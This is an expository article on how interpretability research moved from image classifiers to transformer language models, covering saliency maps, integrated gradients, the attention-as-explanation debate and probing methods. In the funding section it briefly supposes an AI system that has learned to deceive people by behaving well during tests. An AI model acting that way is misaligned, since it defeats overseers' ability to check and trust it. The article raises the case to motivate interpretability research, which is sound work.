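# Transfer of interpretability research from vision networks to transformer language models

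## What kinds of network were studied, and when did attention shift?

Interpretability research is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers design this procedure and the general layout of the network, so they specify how the network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Nobody picks the final parameter values, and nothing in those values shows what they are for.

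Between 2012 and 2020, most of the prominent interpretability work studied image classifiers. From 2021, some of the same researchers, joined by many newcomers, asked the same questions about language models, which are built quite differently. This shift tests how far knowledge about one kind of network applies to another.

### Neurons, weights and directions

A neuron in one of these networks multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a number called a weight, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. It passes the total through a simple function, which in the image networks discussed below is usually the ReLU. The ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that do this in parallel, and their activations become the input of the next layer.

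Suppose a neuron receives input from three others, which respond to wheels, windows and fur. Its weights for them are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.0, and its bias is −0.5. On a photograph of a car the three earlier neurons have activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so the total is

(0.8 × 2.0) + (0.6 × 1.0) − (1.0 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.2

and the activation is 1.2. On a photograph of a dog the three activations might be 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. The total is then −2.04, which the ReLU turns into zero. The neuron behaves as a crude car detector. These numbers are invented, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a real neuron that detects cars from wheels and windows in much this way.

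The three activations for the car photograph, (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), also mark a point in the layer's activation space, which has three dimensions, one per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted mixture of neurons. The wheel neuron alone is the direction (1, 0, 0). The mixture (0.8, 0.6, 0) is another direction, and the car photograph scores (0.8 × 2.0) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 2.2 along it. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and as many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

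Directions matter because a network may represent a property of its input with a mixture of neurons rather than a single one. Researchers call such a property a feature, and usually take a feature to be a direction. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, a part of the network small enough to study on its own. The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with this line of work, said he could point to examples, and to toy models where the features are known in advance, but had no compelling general definition.

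### An image classifier and a language model

The image network that researchers examined most closely is InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. About a hundred of these categories are kinds of dog. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of weights, such as five by five, rather than a single weight. Each cell gives the effect of the earlier neuron at one relative position. For example, the neuron that detects cars has positive weights for windows in the upper cells and for wheels in the lower ones.

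Because the grid is the same everywhere, researchers count a detector once, however many positions it covers. By that count InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill, an online machine learning journal, described as a large number but one that a group effort could handle. The work was also easier because the wiring is local and fixed, so a given neuron always receives input from the same neighbourhood of the picture, whatever the picture shows. Pixels also helped because they are continuous, so a slight change in brightness still produces a valid pixel. In feature visualisation, a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts it little by little until a chosen neuron responds strongly, then looks at the resulting image for a hint of what the neuron detects.

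A transformer language model starts from text, which a preliminary step cuts into tokens, that is, words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete. There is no token a little way from "cat" towards "dog", so the trick of nudging the input has no direct equivalent. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and passes these lists through a long stack of layers of two alternating kinds:

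- An attention layer moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. Which positions those are depends on the text itself, whereas the reach of a convolutional neuron is the same for every input.
- An MLP layer (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron") consists of ordinary neurons like the one in the example above, and processes each token separately.

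Every layer adds its result to a running sum for each token. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of what comes next. To write a sentence, the software picks a high-scoring token, appends it and runs the model again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed what attention contributes by considering a model with no layers. Such a model can predict the next token only from the present one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but earlier tokens don't affect its prediction.

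The two kinds of network also differ in size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers by Elhage and colleagues' count. In large models, the list of numbers for each token can have tens of thousands of entries, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the list has entries. One layer of such a model can thus have more neurons than all of InceptionV1. People working by hand could no longer realistically study a network neuron by neuron, which was already ambitious for an image classifier.

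### What researchers hope to find, and who pays for it

In the same talk, Olah compared a trained network to a compiled computer program. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file that a machine can run but people can hardly read. Training a neural network produces something like the binary, but no source code ever existed. In this comparison, the parameters are the binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, and the activations are the program's state as it runs. The most ambitious aim of interpretability research is to recover something like the missing source code. Olah guessed that, for any interesting network, this would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it. Much interpretability research has smaller aims, such as finding which parts of an input influenced an output, or whether a layer's activations contain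 a particular piece of information.

People worried about AI safety want to understand how models work internally because the usual check, testing a model's behaviour, covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such testing is weakest where the stakes are highest. If a system had learned to deceive people, its good behaviour during tests would be poor evidence that it was safe, and one would want to examine its mechanism directly. Olah hopes for a guarantee that a model will never deliberately do some particular harmful thing in any situation it could be in. He called this aim "kind of crazy" and said the field was nowhere near it.

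Concern about AI safety has brought money to this research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, have given millions in grants for it. Anthropic also pays for a large team of its own. Bereska and Gavves, in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), treat the safety motive as one of the things that distinguish the field from other work on explaining AI. But Barez and colleagues said in their 2026 survey that it was not clear whether current methods could deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

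The safety motive probably also helps explain the shift to language models. A researcher motivated by curiosity can keep studying InceptionV1 for as long as it is interesting, but one who worries about the most capable systems has to move on when newer systems overtake it. By 2021, the most capable systems were language models.

### From pictures to text, 2013 to 2021

Modern interpretability research began soon after AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus circulated a method for showing what the parts of a convolutional network respond to. They found that early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. That year Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman also circulated the gradient-based saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output. Saliency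 became the dominant approach for image models. Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing were analysing text models, largely with their own methods.

Olah and two colleagues published their work on feature visualisation in Distill in 2017. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain individual neurons through their weights, and this grew into a project at OpenAI. *Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 as the first article of the Distill Circuits thread, a series of short papers meant to explain InceptionV1 piece by piece. The series ran until April 2021 and had nine authors in all.

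Choosing an image model was natural at the time. Saphra counted references in the proceedings of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language processing ones. But the balance was already shifting. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The company announced the departure of Amodei, then a vice president, in an organizational update on 29 December (2020). He and Olah helped found Anthropic, and Amodei recalls that they made interpretability central to the new company and decided to apply it to language. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021, was the first paper in the Transformer Circuits thread, a new series that took its name and aim from the earlier Distill thread. Elhage and colleagues wrote that no comparable project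 yet existed for transformers. They started with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers.

Only some of the people who studied vision networks moved on to transformers. Of the nine people who wrote the Distill thread, only Olah also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Another, Shan Carter, was writing with the Anthropic team by the time of its April 2024 *Circuits Updates*. *Zoom In* acknowledges comments or support from four colleagues who later co-wrote the 2021 paper, including Amodei. The ideas therefore passed directly from one project to the other, but most of the hands-on experience with InceptionV1 did not, at least at first, and the people who did the detailed work on transformers were largely new to the project.

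The field's name dates from the same years. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability". He has explained that around 2018 many of his colleagues at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had lost faith in saliency maps, and one senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a label that would make such sceptics take a second look. Saliency maps score the parts of an input, whereas he was attempting circuit analysis, which tries to work out how a network's weights amount to an algorithm. *Zoom In* still used the phrase "mechanistic implementations" of neurons. The 2021 paper gave the first explicit definition of the full term, describing it as an attempt to reverse engineer a model's detailed computations. The term has since spread to almost any study of a model's internals, but Olah first used it to distinguish his work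 from other research on vision networks. He then took it to language models, where saliency maps had never been the main method.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues conjectured that different networks learn similar features and circuits, a claim they called universality, but admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. If it was mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". The models did change, and by the end of 2021 Elhage and colleagues had concluded that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking for language models. The question is which ideas and tools from the study of image classifiers still carried over to transformers, and why only those did.

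## Did saliency maps and attention weights explain text models?

Saliency maps were among the first vision tools that researchers tried on text models, and the calculation needed almost no changes. It requires only that a model's output vary smoothly with its input numbers, which is true of a text model once it has turned words into embeddings. It was much less clear whether the resulting scores explained anything. People had mostly judged saliency maps for images by looking at them, and experiments from 2018 onward showed how unreliable that was. Researchers also proposed attention weights as an explanation of text models, and the debate over them was largely about what counts as an explanation.

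### The gradient and its blind spot

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates saliency maps with a linear model. If a classifier's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would measure that pixel's influence. A real network is nonlinear, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The weights of this local approximation form the gradient, w = ∂S/∂I, where S is the class score and I is the image. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes with one pixel value. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across each pixel's three channels.

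Computing a saliency map takes one backward pass through the network. The maps also located objects fairly well, even though the network had learned only from category labels. In a 2013 contest to draw boxes around objects, Simonyan and colleagues' entry had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

Gradients miss an input's effect wherever the output has levelled off. For example, a network with a single ReLU can compute f(x) = min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and the saliency map assigns x zero importance.

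Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

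Here F is the model's output, i is the index of one input number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point on the path is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards. The integral is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path.

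The score of 1 equals f(2) − f(0). The scores of all the inputs always add up to the change in output between baseline and input, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The function g(x) = x/2 also rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points, so x again gets a score of 1. But a small change to x at 2 changes g and not f, so the score can't be used to predict the effect of a small change.

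Blair Bilodeau and three colleagues proved a far more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For reasonably flexible models, any method that satisfies two common requirements, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about a model's behaviour. This includes integrated gradients. The practical lesson is to choose the question first, and often to answer it by running the model on altered inputs.

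Even methods with similar guarantees can give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the entire output to x₁. Another method, from economics, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, and attributes half the output to each. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one result to the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

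### What changed when the input was text

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the plain gradient, a method from vision, to three recurrent networks that classified the sentiment of a sentence. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Two of the three were LSTMs, which have gates that control what stays in the summary. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had the highest saliency in all three networks, and it stood out more sharply in the LSTMs.

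These models represented each word as a list of 60 numbers, so each word received 60 scores. Li and colleagues plotted all of them, but highlighting words requires a single score per word, and that score depends on how the 60 are combined. A common method multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the products. If a word has the embedding (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient (0.4, 0.2), the products are 0.2 and −0.2, so the word scores zero. Adding the absolute values of the gradient instead gives 0.6, which might be the highest score in the sentence.

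Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is harder for text than for images. A black image is a valid picture that people would agree shows nothing, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word. They argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points along the path from the baseline to the input aren't words either, so on text the method averages gradients at inputs the model never receives in use.

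Saliency scores could still give useful hints. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer required, the scores correctly identified "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer. They also showed that the model treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer can act on that finding without understanding the model's intermediate layers.

But Li and colleagues had already found a case where the saliency map did not match the model's behaviour. Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of their networks had high saliency only on the second clause. The network classified that clause alone as positive but the full sentence as very negative, so it must have used the first clause despite its low saliency. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear model.

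Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the word with the lowest score instead of highlighting the words with the highest scores, as was usual. They then recomputed the scores and repeated the process for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. If the scores measured importance, as people assumed, the remaining words should have been the important ones.

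The words that saliency methods ranked as most important often made little sense to people. In one example, a model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage on Nikola Tesla. Removing the lowest-ranked words one by one reduced the question to "did", but the model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On three tasks (reading comprehension, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images), the reduced text averaged about two words. People scored 32 out of 100 with the reduced reading-comprehension questions, against 81 with the originals. When asked to choose between these reduced questions and ones shortened by random deletion, they were split almost evenly.

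The highlighting was also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues mostly blamed the models, which had never been trained to be unsure about nonsense. To support this, they fine-tuned the models to be less certain on reduced inputs. Accuracy hardly changed, and reduced reading questions grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. This is a fair defence of the scores, because a word the model ignores should get a low score, even if that word is "Broncos" in a question about the Broncos. Even so, when a heat map highlights a sensible-looking set of words, the model might give the same answer without most of them.

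### Testing the maps against a broken network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that many saliency maps for vision networks looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a trained network. A map could therefore look convincing but contain no information about the model. The paper proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps stay the same, they can't be showing what the network learned.

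The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to score coarse regions of the image. Guided backpropagation failed. This popular variant produces crisper pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, but the pictures did not change no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

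Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the trained weights in several blocks of the network were replaced with random ones, the outline of a bird was still visible in the saliency map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the original and new rankings fell to zero almost at once.

Two inventors of integrated gradients had already objected to a workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), attributed the apparent insensitivity to two choices in the analysis: dropping the signs of the scores and counting black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any network, and two maps that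 share so many zeros are bound to look alike. Without the black pixels, the correlation between unsigned maps levelled off at about 0.4, roughly what results from multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers. They added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that this experiment had failed to show it was untrustworthy.

Later critics questioned the tests themselves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of pictures had distorted the results. If an image contains a single centred object, a good map of a trained network and a map of an untrained one may both highlight that object. So they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant picture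 for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that pure noise scores very well on the weight-randomisation test, because no two noise maps look alike. The test therefore favours the plain gradient, which is noisy in ReLU networks. They also blurred parts of each image in order of their saliency scores and measured the effect on the prediction. On this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the earlier ranking.

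They also objected that the test is hard to interpret in image networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward and add it to the layer's output. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. This objection matters more for language models because transformers add each layer's output to a running sum in the same way, so the test would probably be just as hard to interpret there.

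The checks are therefore a poor way to rank methods. But neither critique is a defense of maps that ignore the model, and the warning about relying on visual inspection still holds. The warning arguably matters more for text, where a highlighted word such as "hate" looks right to any reader, regardless of what the model did with it.

### Is attention an explanation?

An attention weight looks like a ready-made saliency score. In text classifiers of the late 2010s, an LSTM typically produced one vector per word, and an attention component gave the vectors weights that added up to 1. The classifier then made its prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. Many papers showed these weights as heat maps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction.

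Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two things that should hold if attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main model was an LSTM that read the text in both directions, trained on tasks including sentiment analysis, news topic classification, diagnosis from hospital records and question answering.

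Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention weights and gradients, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When the LSTM was replaced with a much simpler component that processed each word separately, the range rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector before attention is applied, so a high weight on the seventh vector does not apply to the seventh word alone.

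For the other test, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on "waste". An alternative set of weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both sets, where 0 means negative. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

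In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the largest attention weight mattered more than others. They set it to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision flipped, then did the same with a weight chosen at random. They called the evidence from single weights "tentatively positive", but in many cases neither deletion changed the decision, so the comparison provided little information about those cases.

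The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), accepted the finding that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients but criticized the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and picked new ones for each text separately. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if no alternative existed. Nobody had shown that a trained model could produce such weights consistently.

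Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTM classifiers. The simplest gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets this barely reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Attention contributed almost nothing on these datasets, so its weights could hardly explain the predictions. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest agreement between attention and gradients on the second dataset. But on the diabetes records, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

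They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the starting point alone changes attention. Attention varied surprisingly little on short film-review sentences, but it varied a good deal for one of the two classes in the diabetes records, which made the alternative weights found there less impressive.

Next, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions while its attention differed as much as possible. Such models existed, but their attention differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. Finally, they passed different sets of weights to a small model that processed each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help a model that can't use context.

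| Weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These are F1 scores. The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the small model learned for itself on all four datasets. The adversary's weights did much worse than the LSTM's on three datasets, but just as well on the anaemia records. So the original weights usually contain information about the words that the alternatives lack. The adversary may also be hard to build outside simple classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an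 attempt to extend the method to question answering and to judging how sentences relate did not produce different attention distributions.

The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that gives the reason the model made a particular prediction. If two incompatible heat maps fit the same output, neither can be a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. Their last test sets an even weaker standard, since it measures whether the weights are a useful guide to which words matter for the task. A heat map could pass that test and still be wrong about how the LSTM reached a particular answer. Jain and Wallace's standard is the relevant one for checking a model's reasoning, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not show that attention weights meet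 it.

### Attention and relevance in a full transformer

Both sides based their conclusions on LSTMs with a single attention component. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in 2017 that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can influence an output. A transformer has far more of these routes because it has many attention heads, MLP layers and a residual stream.

The 2021 circuits work by Elhage and colleagues helps identify when an attention pattern misleads. It distinguished between the weights that determine where an attention head copies from and those that determine what it copies. The pattern shows only where the head copies from. Beyond the first layer, the vector at a given position may also contain information that an earlier head copied from another position. Treating attention to a position as attention to its token is therefore safest in the first layer, where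 each position still holds little more than its own token.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to correct for the second problem. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes that average in equal parts with a pattern in which each token attends only to itself, to allow for the running sum, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Suppose that in layer 1 the token B attends only to A, while C attends only to itself, and that in layer 2 C attends only to B. The layer 2 pattern alone assigns all the weight to B. Rollout assigns ½ to C, ¼ to B and ¼ to A, so it includes A's indirect influence through B. But it still doesn't account for what the heads copy, and it leaves out the MLP layers.

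Layer-wise relevance propagation, another method from vision research, does include them. It starts from the output score and distributes it backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The car neuron in the earlier example had a total of 1.2, made up of 1.6 from wheels, 0.6 from windows, −0.5 from fur and −0.5 from the bias. If its share of the output score is 0.6, then wheels receive 0.8, windows 0.3, fur −0.25 and the bias −0.25.

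Sundararajan and colleagues objected that this method can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. That is a defect if the scores are meant to describe what a network computes, but arguably not if they are meant to describe how it does so.

The rule assumes fixed weights, but a transformer's attention weights depend on the text. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Reduan Achtibat and colleagues derived separate rules for attention and for the other steps that the original rule doesn't fit. They found that their method gave more faithful scores than competing methods on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. The original rule needed substantial changes before it worked on language models, whereas the plain gradient had needed almost none.

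In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues consider input attribution useful for debugging and for a first look at a model, but insufficient for learning how the model computed its answer. They also note that different methods can still give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, circuit researchers still present attention patterns much like saliency maps, but more often support them with experiments that intervene on the model. Researchers now also use gradients to quickly estimate which internal components matter, a method called attribution patching.

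## What had language researchers already built?

Attribution patching approximates activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Language researchers were using activation patching by 2020, before the circuits project moved to transformers. They had also been training probes since about 2015. Probes are small classifiers that predict some property of the input from a model's activations. Activation patching and probing are now standard in mechanistic interpretability, and neither came from the study of InceptionV1.

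### Reading a layer with a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs labelled text, such as sentences in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher runs the sentences through a trained model, leaves its weights alone, and records the activations at one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from those activations. The simplest kind is linear. Given the activations h, it computes

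softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row of W is a direction in activation space. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the method on image models. They placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and trained each one to predict the ImageNet category. The error rate fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% after the last block, improving at almost every step. The layers can't add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, so the improvement must come from how they arrange the existing information. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph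 of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from it.

Language researchers were already using much the same technique. In August 2016, two months before Alain and Bengio's paper, Yossi Adi and colleagues circulated a study that tested whether sentence representations contained facts such as the sentence's length. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the categories that the network had been trained to output, whereas language researchers mostly looked for properties that the model had not been explicitly trained to predict, above all grammar.

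Language researchers most often studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in words hidden from a text. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed it for eight kinds of linguistic label. They measured which layers a probe relied on when given a weighted mixture of all layers, and how much its score improved as they added layers one at a time. On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers had traditionally built language software as a series of separate programs in roughly this order.

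The order held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the probes identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The two measures also gave different results for which layers mattered most. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement in score came in the first seven layers, but the probes put most weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that simple statistical cues settle many examples early and that only the harder ones need the later layers.

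A part-of-speech probe looks at one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's activations contain a sentence's entire grammatical tree, in which lines connect each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of lines between them. Their probe is a single matrix B, which transforms the words' vectors so that the squared distance between any two of them comes as close as possible to their distance in the tree:

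d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In "the chef ran", "the" depends on "chef" and "chef" depends on "ran", so the tree distances are 1 between neighbours and 2 between "the" and "ran". Suppose B moves the three words to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree distances exactly. The same B has to work for every sentence. A program recovers the tree for a new sentence by linking its words so that the total predicted distance between linked words is as small as possible.

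This procedure recovered 82.5% of the lines in the correct trees from the best layer of the larger BERT. Linking each word to the next one recovered 48.9%, and the best baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights, recovered 59.8%. Projecting the vectors from 1,024 dimensions down to 64 or 128 was enough to get the full benefit. Hewitt and Manning developed the probe while studying ELMo, a recurrent language model, then applied it unchanged to BERT, a transformer, where it worked better.

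### What does a successful probe prove?

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Alain and Bengio had already seen a hint of this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where probes on untrained layers with random weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real part-of-speech task, so "cat" might get tag 12 in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control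 task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. The control can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore only mean that it makes individual words easier to identify.

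Other researchers agreed that a control was needed but objected to this one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task a word always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which makes it a poor imitation of a linguistic task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that succeeds by memorising scores worse on this measure because a larger probe takes more bits to describe.

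Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the details to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes, on a Llama and a Qwen model, beat that control.

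A selective probe still can't establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting the information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they had the 12-layer version of BERT predict words from the edited activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

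| Property removed | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction, unedited (%) | Word prediction, random directions removed (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
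| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily find the starts of phrases, yet removing that information from the last layer did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech did a lot of harm, and BERT began to produce words such as "rotate" where the text had "and". The most dramatic figure in the table needs care, because deleting 585 of 768 directions at random already lowers accuracy by 38 points. The result for 12 part-of-speech types is more convincing, because random deletion lowers accuracy by less than 5 points and targeted deletion lowers it by 32.

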